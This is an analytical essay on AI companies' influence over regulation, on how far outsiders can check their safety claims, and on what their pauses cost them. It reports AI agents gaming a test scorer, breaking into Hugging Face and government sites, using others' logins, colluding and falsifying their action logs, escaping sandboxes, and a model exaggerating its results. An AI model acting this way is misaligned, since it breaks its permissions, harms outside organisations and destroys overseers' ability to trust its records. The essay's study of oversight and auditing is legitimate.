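Newspapers also help to set the agenda. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms by which companies might capture regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles. One mechanism was "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety or ethics without doing anything meaningful. They took 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, spread across 89 of the articles.

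The choice of articles strongly affected the findings. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The method also required a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled their disagreements by discussion. Some of the mechanisms, such as disregarding copyright law, don't necessarily involve influencing a regulator.

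Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their 249 instances could not satisfy Carpenter's test. The most common of the 11 recurring arguments they found was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. None was that AI is so dangerous it needs strict rules, so these arguments do not support the competitors' claim that companies use warnings to get burdensome laws. However, the researchers were looking for arguments that excuse capture, and might not have counted a call for tougher regulation as one.

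### From a company's claim to an official's

Researchers can look for influence more directly by following a claim from a company to an official. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of recordings from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She argues that industry witnesses promoted three ideas, which senators then took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were serving the national interest by building it.

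In her best example, Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the company's qualification. Blumenthal may have got the idea elsewhere, but this is how one would expect a company's hopes to become an official's assumptions. The European Parliament archive unit's overstatement about Anthropic's training method, which Yew and Judge reported, is a similar case.

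Another of Leach's examples has the order of events backwards. She quotes Nvidia's chief scientist saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third, so Booker cannot have borrowed it from the scientist's testimony.

Leach coded the testimony alone and does not report how often each idea appeared. She says that ten of 16 participants represented industry, but elsewhere she counts 21 witnesses. Her ten seem to include the academics Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she also assigns to the technology industry, though they hardly spoke for the leading companies. Bengio and another witness, Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said he didn't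 think it would happen. Senators therefore heard from people who favoured much stronger action, but were not persuaded by them. Nor did every company witness want light regulation, since Amodei asked that year for testing and auditing.

NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses to the public consultation on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, analysed a collection of letters from this consultation using topic modelling, a statistical method that identifies subjects from words that tend to appear together. Individuals were strongly concerned about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups wrote more about AI development. The finished plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns.

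Individuals can outnumber companies in such consultations. *Lost in Translation* (2025) counted 161 individuals and 106 firms in an Australian one. Despite their numbers, individuals may have had little influence, possibly because their comments tended to be short and to cite few sources, as Tran and colleagues found. An agency looking for technical evidence would find less of it in those comments, even if the concerns were reasonable.

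But the Action Plan's match with business concerns does not show that companies' letters persuaded anyone. The administration had said in advance that the plan should strengthen American "AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. Officials who already wanted that could have written much the same plan without reading the letters, or they could have used the letters to fill in the details, as Hall and Deardorff would expect. Finding out which happened would require comparing drafts from before and after the letters arrived.

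## Do the reports hold up when outsiders check them?

Officials who rely on company evidence need to know whether it is accurate and complete. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a seller will reveal nearly everything it knows about its product even if no law requires it to.

Suppose ten developers have safety scores from 1 to 10, and each can either prove its score or keep quiet. If all of them keep quiet, a customer assumes the average, 5.5, so developers with scores of 6 or more do better by proving them. The customer now knows that a silent developer scored 5 or less and assumes an average of 3, so the developers with scores of 4 and 5 prove theirs too. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, because it has nothing to gain from disclosure.

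The argument works only if customers can check claims and know that every developer has a score. If nobody can check, a developer that scored 2 can claim a 9. If some developers never ran the test, one that scored badly can stay silent, and customers won't know whether it has a score at all.

Both conditions often fail in AI safety. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay by harmoniousdiscourse, reports that by early August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the major Chinese developers had disclosed nothing comparable. The essay calls the other companies' silence "evidence of nothing at all". This goes slightly too far, since a company that had searched its records and found nothing would probably want to say so, but outsiders cannot tell which of the silent companies have searched.

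Anthropic did not know about its three break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, and two of the three organisations affected had not noticed anything. In a British government evaluation that began on 25 July, testers identified 19 unsanctioned events. OpenAI disclosed that two of them involved its own models and that the rest involved those of another laboratory, which it did not name. OpenAI got bad publicity for this disclosure, but the other laboratory did not.

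### Tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The company's central claim was that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats this claim.

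The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model the same month. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

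Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, which focused on industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version finished that simulation in three of ten attempts and the first simulation in six of ten.

Willison (2026) concluded in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that AISI's analysis supports Anthropic's claims. This is mostly right, since AISI and Anthropic agree that the model is much better at hacking than its predecessors. But AISI tested attacks on practice targets and did not count vulnerabilities in real operating systems, so its results neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's claim about thousands of such vulnerabilities.

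AISI also noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Three accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI (2026) first described the break-in on 21 July, writing that its models had gone to extreme lengths to obtain the solutions to a hacking test. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, and said that OpenAI's own security team had discovered the activity "internally".

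The longer technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August is less flattering. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's investigation began only on 19 July, after an internal alert, and led the company to its own models a day later.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were misusing an internal system, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI shut that system down after discovering that agents had taken control of it. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents got out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks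 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI published much that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. But it did so five weeks after the first account, when many people had already formed a view of what had happened.

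On the same day as OpenAI's technical report, METR published an investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) corrected OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

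About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

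The motive matters for regulation. A legislator who read only the July account might require companies to guard their test answers better. METR's findings make a stronger case for keeping records that a model cannot alter, since both investigators and automated monitors depend on them.

The two August reports agree on which models took part and on the main dates, but they differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI still wrote that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for material that might help with their tasks, including solutions. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and was not allowed to check the report's claims as part of the investigation. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

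In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compared OpenAI's report with the one Hugging Face had published in July. Hugging Face included code and evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI wrote almost entirely in prose and left out the instructions it had given the agents. OpenAI did not respond when she asked about them. METR partly filled this gap by reporting that OpenAI had instructed the agents to use one specific method and warned them that they would fail if they used another.

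### What OpenAI had not mentioned

METR did not investigate whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. On 28 July OpenAI had written that it knew of no other activity on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion, and of only a few cases in which models had used exposed login details on other services.

By September, outsiders had found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten undisclosed websites to pass messages to each other, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), which drew on six independent investigations. These were in addition to the German site that, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), OpenAI had kept quiet about for weeks. Reuters judged that the message-passing did not amount to hacking, so OpenAI's July statement may have been literally true, but it still gave readers a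 poor idea of how often OpenAI's agents did things nobody had approved.

In a letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) described a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than OpenAI had disclosed and said he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Representative Greg Casar (2026) called OpenAI's answers to his questions insufficient because it had not released the logs he had requested.

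On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. OpenAI had found no access to non-public information at the commission, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. The Census data was also public, but the agents had reached it with someone else's login details, as Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* explains.

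Transluce had told OpenAI about some of this activity. On the same day, Transluce announced a case that OpenAI had not mentioned, a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) then described a second failed attempt, against Canada's national archive. It also reported aggressive use of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states.

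Cable and colleagues found no case in this data of an agent reaching non-public information. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times therefore overstated what happened on the US sites when it said that OpenAI agents had "hacked" US and Australian government websites.

Transluce also became less certain about who was responsible. On 25 September it said that the agents in the Education Department case appeared to come from OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that by 1 October Transluce did "not confidently attribute" the two failed attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled the company's earlier activity. The agents seemed to be answering a question from a Google benchmark, which other developers could also have been using. Transluce had worked from public records of web traffic. OpenAI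 has logs that could probably settle the question, and it said it was still investigating.

OpenAI and Transluce agree that nobody broke into the American systems, but they have not established whose agents tried to. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the company was continuing its review and notifying organisations when it found that their systems might have been affected.

### The Medicare portal and the espionage report

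The Australian case was more serious. On 18 June, an OpenAI model in training was researching public medicine data when it got into a Medicare statistics portal and reached both public and non-public files. Officials said the portal contained no individual medical information. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September.

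That was 12 weeks after the access, and one day after Lehane had asked Congress to require prompt written notice in such cases. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. The Australian government could not begin to check this until OpenAI told it where to look. OpenAI may have needed part of those 12 weeks to find the incident in its own records. But once a company knows that its model has entered a government system, it can send a short warning before it finishes investigating.

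A company can also disclose an incident without giving outsiders a way to check its account. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Security researchers objected that the report had very little technical detail. It left out the traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders normally use to search their own networks for the same attacker.

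Anthropic said that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who may have received more detail than it published. It also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results during the campaign. Without the missing detail, the most striking figure, the 80 to 90 per cent, rests on Anthropic's reading of its own logs, though this does not show that the campaign was invented. The company's September 2026 threat report is somewhat better supported, because Microsoft had independently described one of the campaigns in it.

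### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tries to compare companies more systematically. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

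| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D | F |
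| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

The three leading companies got their best grades for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling far more powerful systems. A legislator who judged them by the quality of their publications would therefore overestimate their preparations, by the panel's standards. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause.

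The panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company tested for a broad range of dangers and worked with many outside testers. The institute published the ranking in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents had been misusing its test environments since May, but no reviewer could have learned that from public documents and a survey. The grade measures how much testing OpenAI does and is little evidence of whether it can test safely.

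Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about a model rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation, and that readers usually cannot tell whether the company has softened or withheld bad results.

The index has its own biases. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Companies therefore get some credit for agreeing with the institute that grades them. The index's introduction also presents Anthropic's claims about Mythos as established fact, even though the report calls for outside verification.

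### Who lets the evaluators in

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers normally share non-public information with outsiders under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, and places the best current practice at AAL-1, the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and nobody yet knows how to do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Transluce and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them, although their low rating of current practice applies to their own work too.

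METR's Hugging Face investigation is a good example of an outside check because METR published the terms. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and added one of METR's seven questions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR kept the right to describe these terms, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where METR noted it.

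OpenAI at first gave the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts that it had selected. METR noted in its drafts that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set, about 1,300 transcripts in total, and METR substantially revised its findings. OpenAI deserves credit for this, and it makes Blumenthal's complaint about restricted auditing look a little one-sided. But OpenAI chose to give the extra access, and if it had refused, METR would have had to publish a much weaker report or none.

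METR also depended on OpenAI's technology. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, analyse most of them. The model made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The team had no access to the other model, which had done most of the attacking.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the investigation. Gomez's comparison with credit-rating agencies is therefore only partly apt. A rating agency that gave a poor grade risked losing a paying customer, whereas METR could lose access.

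METR acknowledges this pressure, writing that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it knew a critical report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR probably softened some criticisms because it would need OpenAI's cooperation again.

Industry sceptics object instead that METR has financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Those ties would be a weak reason to expect leniency towards OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. They would matter much more if METR became one of the evaluators embedded at Anthropic, as Amodei has suggested it could.

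A government institute doesn't depend on the companies for money, because taxpayers fund it, but it still needs their cooperation. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) reported in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that some analysts already worried that the first such institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, were working so closely with industry that it might affect their impartiality.

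Conrad Stosz of Transluce asked in the Los Angeles Times report whether embedded evaluators would be able to "thoroughly investigate" without losing their independence. Transluce needed no company's permission for its own work on government websites. It chose what to look for and published the results, but could not establish whose agents it had found. METR knew whose agents it was studying and could read their reasoning, but had to stop at 13 July. A useful embedded evaluator would need METR's access and Transluce's freedom to choose what to investigate.

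METR has said that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Investigators would have to find out whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR had six days at OpenAI, and the agreement excluded both questions.

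## Do warnings and promises cost the companies anything?

Outsiders can check only part of what a company says about its safety work, but they can often see what the company gives up. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, while one that publishes a warning loses almost nothing. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when such a sacrifice should change an observer's mind.

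### Spence's signalling model

In Spence's example, an employer cannot see how able a job applicant is, but can see whether the applicant has a degree. Suppose able people find studying easier. If graduates earn enough extra to make a degree worthwhile for able people but not for anyone else, only able people will get one. The employer can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

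The same reasoning applies to AI companies. Let B be what a company gains if people believe it is careful, for example through lighter rules, more customers and easier recruitment. An act separates careful companies from careless ones only if:

cost to a careful company < B < cost to a careless company

Suppose, for illustration, that being seen as careful is worth $100 million to a company, and that a report warning that AI could help terrorists costs any company $1 million in staff time. If readers took the report as proof of care, careful and careless companies would both come out $99 million ahead by publishing one. Both would publish, so readers would have no reason to treat the report as proof of care.

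Suppose a company finds a flaw in a finished model. Fixing it would delay the release by three months and lose $300 million in sales. Releasing the model unfixed would cause an expected $290 million of harm, mostly to strangers, and the company would have to pay only $50 million of that in damages. The net cost of delaying is $10 million for a careful company, which counts all of the harm, and $250 million for a careless one, which counts only the damages. If B is $100 million, only the careful company delays.

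The delay stops being informative if the careless company has enough other reasons to delay. If courts would make it pay $220 million in damages, the delay would cost it only $80 million, and it would delay too. It would also delay if B rose to $300 million, perhaps because it was about to sell shares. In either case the public would get the same protection, but nobody could tell from the delay whether a company was careful or careless.

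Economists use *cheap talk* for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check or enforce. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when two drivers agree on who will go first across a narrow bridge. It is much less useful for showing that a company is careful, because careless companies also want people to believe they are careful.

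### Models held back from sale

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations could still use it through Project Glasswing, which the company later extended to about 150 more (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic released a successor with safeguards to the public in June, so it gave up roughly two months of general sales.

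No American law required Anthropic to withhold the model from sale, and the sales it gave up were probably worth a lot. But a company that didn't care about strangers might well have done the same. British government testers confirmed that the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. If criminals had used it to shut down a hospital, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and perhaps an order to withdraw it. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. The decision is decent evidence that Anthropic believed its own warning, but weaker evidence that it cares more about strangers than its competitors do.

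OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. According to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, the model improved on earlier ones in some respects but fell short of the company's standard for staying within its permissions and telling users what work it had done. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Seven weeks later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited the decision as an example of caution.

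These faults would also annoy paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. A business that asks a model to tidy its files does not want it to open the payroll system and then misreport what it did. But OpenAI could have released the model with a warning, as software companies often do with unfinished products, so its decision to wait probably counts slightly in its favour. Nobody outside the company can say how much, because it has not published what the release would have earned.

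### OpenAI's training pauses

Pausing training can cost more than holding back one product, because it delays later models as well. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026.

The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the runs one at a time as it secured them. On 7 August it slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously slowed one of its own models for that reason.

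In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune pointed out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

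OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The pause carried some competitive risk. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Even a careless company would have had good reasons to pause. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, and the company was about to train a model that was better at hacking on the same computer systems. A second attack could have brought lawsuits, new restrictions and the loss of customers. The two-week pause was also short for repairs of this kind, so on its own it is weak evidence that OpenAI is careful.

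OpenAI's added monitoring is harder to explain as damage control. Automated monitors now check the tool use and reasoning of its most capable models during training and evaluation. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run those models. The expense continues after press attention fades, when a careless company would want to cut it, but outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI is still paying it.

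The second pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September a research model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, after teams of its own agents had tried to break out of the new system and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

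OpenAI could have stopped that one leak by correcting the error and carrying on with everything else. It stopped much more than the affected run and says the pause hurt it competitively. This is better evidence of care than the August pause, but it is not conclusive, because OpenAI also had outside pressure to act. The incident was its second known escape in about ten weeks, California's attorney general was investigating, and a third escape would have been very hard to defend.

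Outsiders also know more about how long OpenAI stopped than about what it repaired. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

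### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had maintained that it had no need to slow down, but on 31 August it announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into outside organisations during such tests, so stopping them was an obvious precaution for any company, careful or not. OpenAI's pause two weeks earlier had also made it more awkward for Anthropic to carry on.

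The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is more informative. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. If so, the company wasn't pausing to clean up after an accident, which is the usual selfish explanation. Anthropic had already sold its shares to the public, so he can't have been trying to attract buyers for that sale.

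Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Those engineers cannot build products while reassigned. But Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for part of the delay.

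The delay is hard to assess mainly because only Anthropic knows what it would have done otherwise. If its computers or data would not have been ready until January anyway, it lost nothing by delaying. There is no sign of this, and a listed company that misled investors about its schedule could face a lawsuit. An outside evaluator with access to the original plan could settle the question quickly. The delay also supports the legislation Amodei is asking for, so Anthropic has a reason to make the delay sound as large as possible.

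### How the promises to pause became weaker

These pauses all happened after the leading companies had weakened their formal promises to pause. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required a pause if safeguards were not ready before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, replaced this requirement with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a risk report every three to six months.

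Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high. It had supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Second, governments had become more interested in economic growth and competition than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded in a report that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

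Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, was more direct. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He thought it better to drop the promise early than to wait until it was about to apply.

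In Spence's terms, the original promise was a much weaker signal than it looked, because Anthropic could avoid the cost of keeping it. The company had always kept the right to revise the promise, and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitment. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

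The promise had some effect. Anthropic developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard, and began using the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse in this way without something like the policy. He attributes this largely to everyone at the company knowing that the goal was public and that its leaders supported it, which made it easier to coordinate across departments. A public goal seems to be enough to get a company to build a filter, but not to make it stop for years.

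In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that its reviewers had found that four companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Anthropic, which had committed to a pause, would now only consider one, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's updated framework let it adjust its requirements if competitors behaved less carefully. Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and Meta had also retreated from its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

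Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are well-known critics of the race to build advanced AI. Their views matter more for the grades they gave than for this finding, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the policies. Anthropic says much the same about its own policy.

### A prediction from 2024

The policy writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in July 2024, writing that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher). They argued that a frontier company depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who have spent billions and will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company with sincere founders would have to behave like any other business or lose its place at the frontier.

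They were right about the outcome 19 months before it happened. "Easily" is more doubtful, because Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it. Revising the policy seems to have become easier since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four new versions between April and July 2026, as many as in the previous 29 months, though some of these may have made the policy stricter.

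Hermle and Leicht's explanation, that investors would not tolerate costly safety measures, is harder to confirm than the prediction. Anthropic and Karnofsky blame competition, politics and unclear tests, and neither mentions pressure from investors. But a company is unlikely to disclose such pressure, and competition matters partly because investors can move their money to a rival. If investors would not tolerate any costly safety measure, however, the pauses of autumn 2026 should not have happened. The theory fits better if investors would accept a delay of a few weeks but not one of a few years.

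### The case against pausing alone

The best defence of the companies is that a promise binding only one of them could make everyone less safe. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless one and stops for six months. For the second half of the pause, the careless developer has the most capable model in the world, along with some of its rival's impatient customers and researchers. The promise has not prevented the dangerous model, and the company building it takes fewer precautions. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

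Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would work as a warning. Because tests cannot yet show convincingly that the models are dangerous, he expects a company that stopped today to look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its competitors to raise money more easily. He adds that a company in the lead is more believable when it proposes that everybody slow down, because it does not seem desperate.

This argument is strong against an open-ended promise to pause, but less persuasive against a short one. Anthropic has since accepted a delay of at least six weeks on its own, and OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and then for 11 days. Neither company has obviously lost its ability to compete as a result. Anthropic could have replaced its old commitment with a limited one, such as a promise to pause for up to three months if a model crossed a threshold without safeguards, and to publish its evidence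 during that time.

Any developer can also make this argument by naming a competitor it considers less careful, so a promise that lapses when competitors are careless may never bind anyone. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a pause in some form. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Nobody had defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Few people expected China to cooperate with a voluntary slowdown, according to Olson, so the companies committed themselves to little by making these offers.

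Karnofsky anticipated that regulators might reach this conclusion. After the change, he wrote, they might see the companies' safety recommendations as "just cheap talk" or conclude that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation. He thought both views were mostly true. A legislator can also accept both, treating Anthropic's recommendations as a proposal for a law without giving the company credit for following them.

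### Making a promise costly to break

Outsiders learn more from a promise to pause if they can see when its condition has been met. The Future of Life Institute found that companies rarely give numerical thresholds. Anthropic's experience shows why this is hard, since nobody could say whether its models had crossed the biological threshold. A company could avoid the problem by tying its promise to a test result, for example by committing to stop if a model correctly answers 80 per cent of a fixed set of questions about making viruses. It might then stop because of a model that turned out to be harmless, but it could no longer argue that it was unsure whether the promise applied.

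Who makes the decision also matters. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, according to the institute. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That rule would be stricter than most, but if OpenAI both writes and approves the documents, it can still decide in its own favour.

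Anthropic's new policy provides for outside reviewers of its risk reports in some circumstances. They would see confidential material and publish their opinion, but they could not stop a model. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic was reluctant to require this sooner because it would have "relatively little recourse" against an unreasonable reviewer. That is a real drawback for the company, but it would also make the review a good signal, since a company with something to hide would have much more to lose.

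A legal requirement matters only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every six and a half minutes at its October revenue rate. Companies would find it much harder to ignore a regulator that could block a release.

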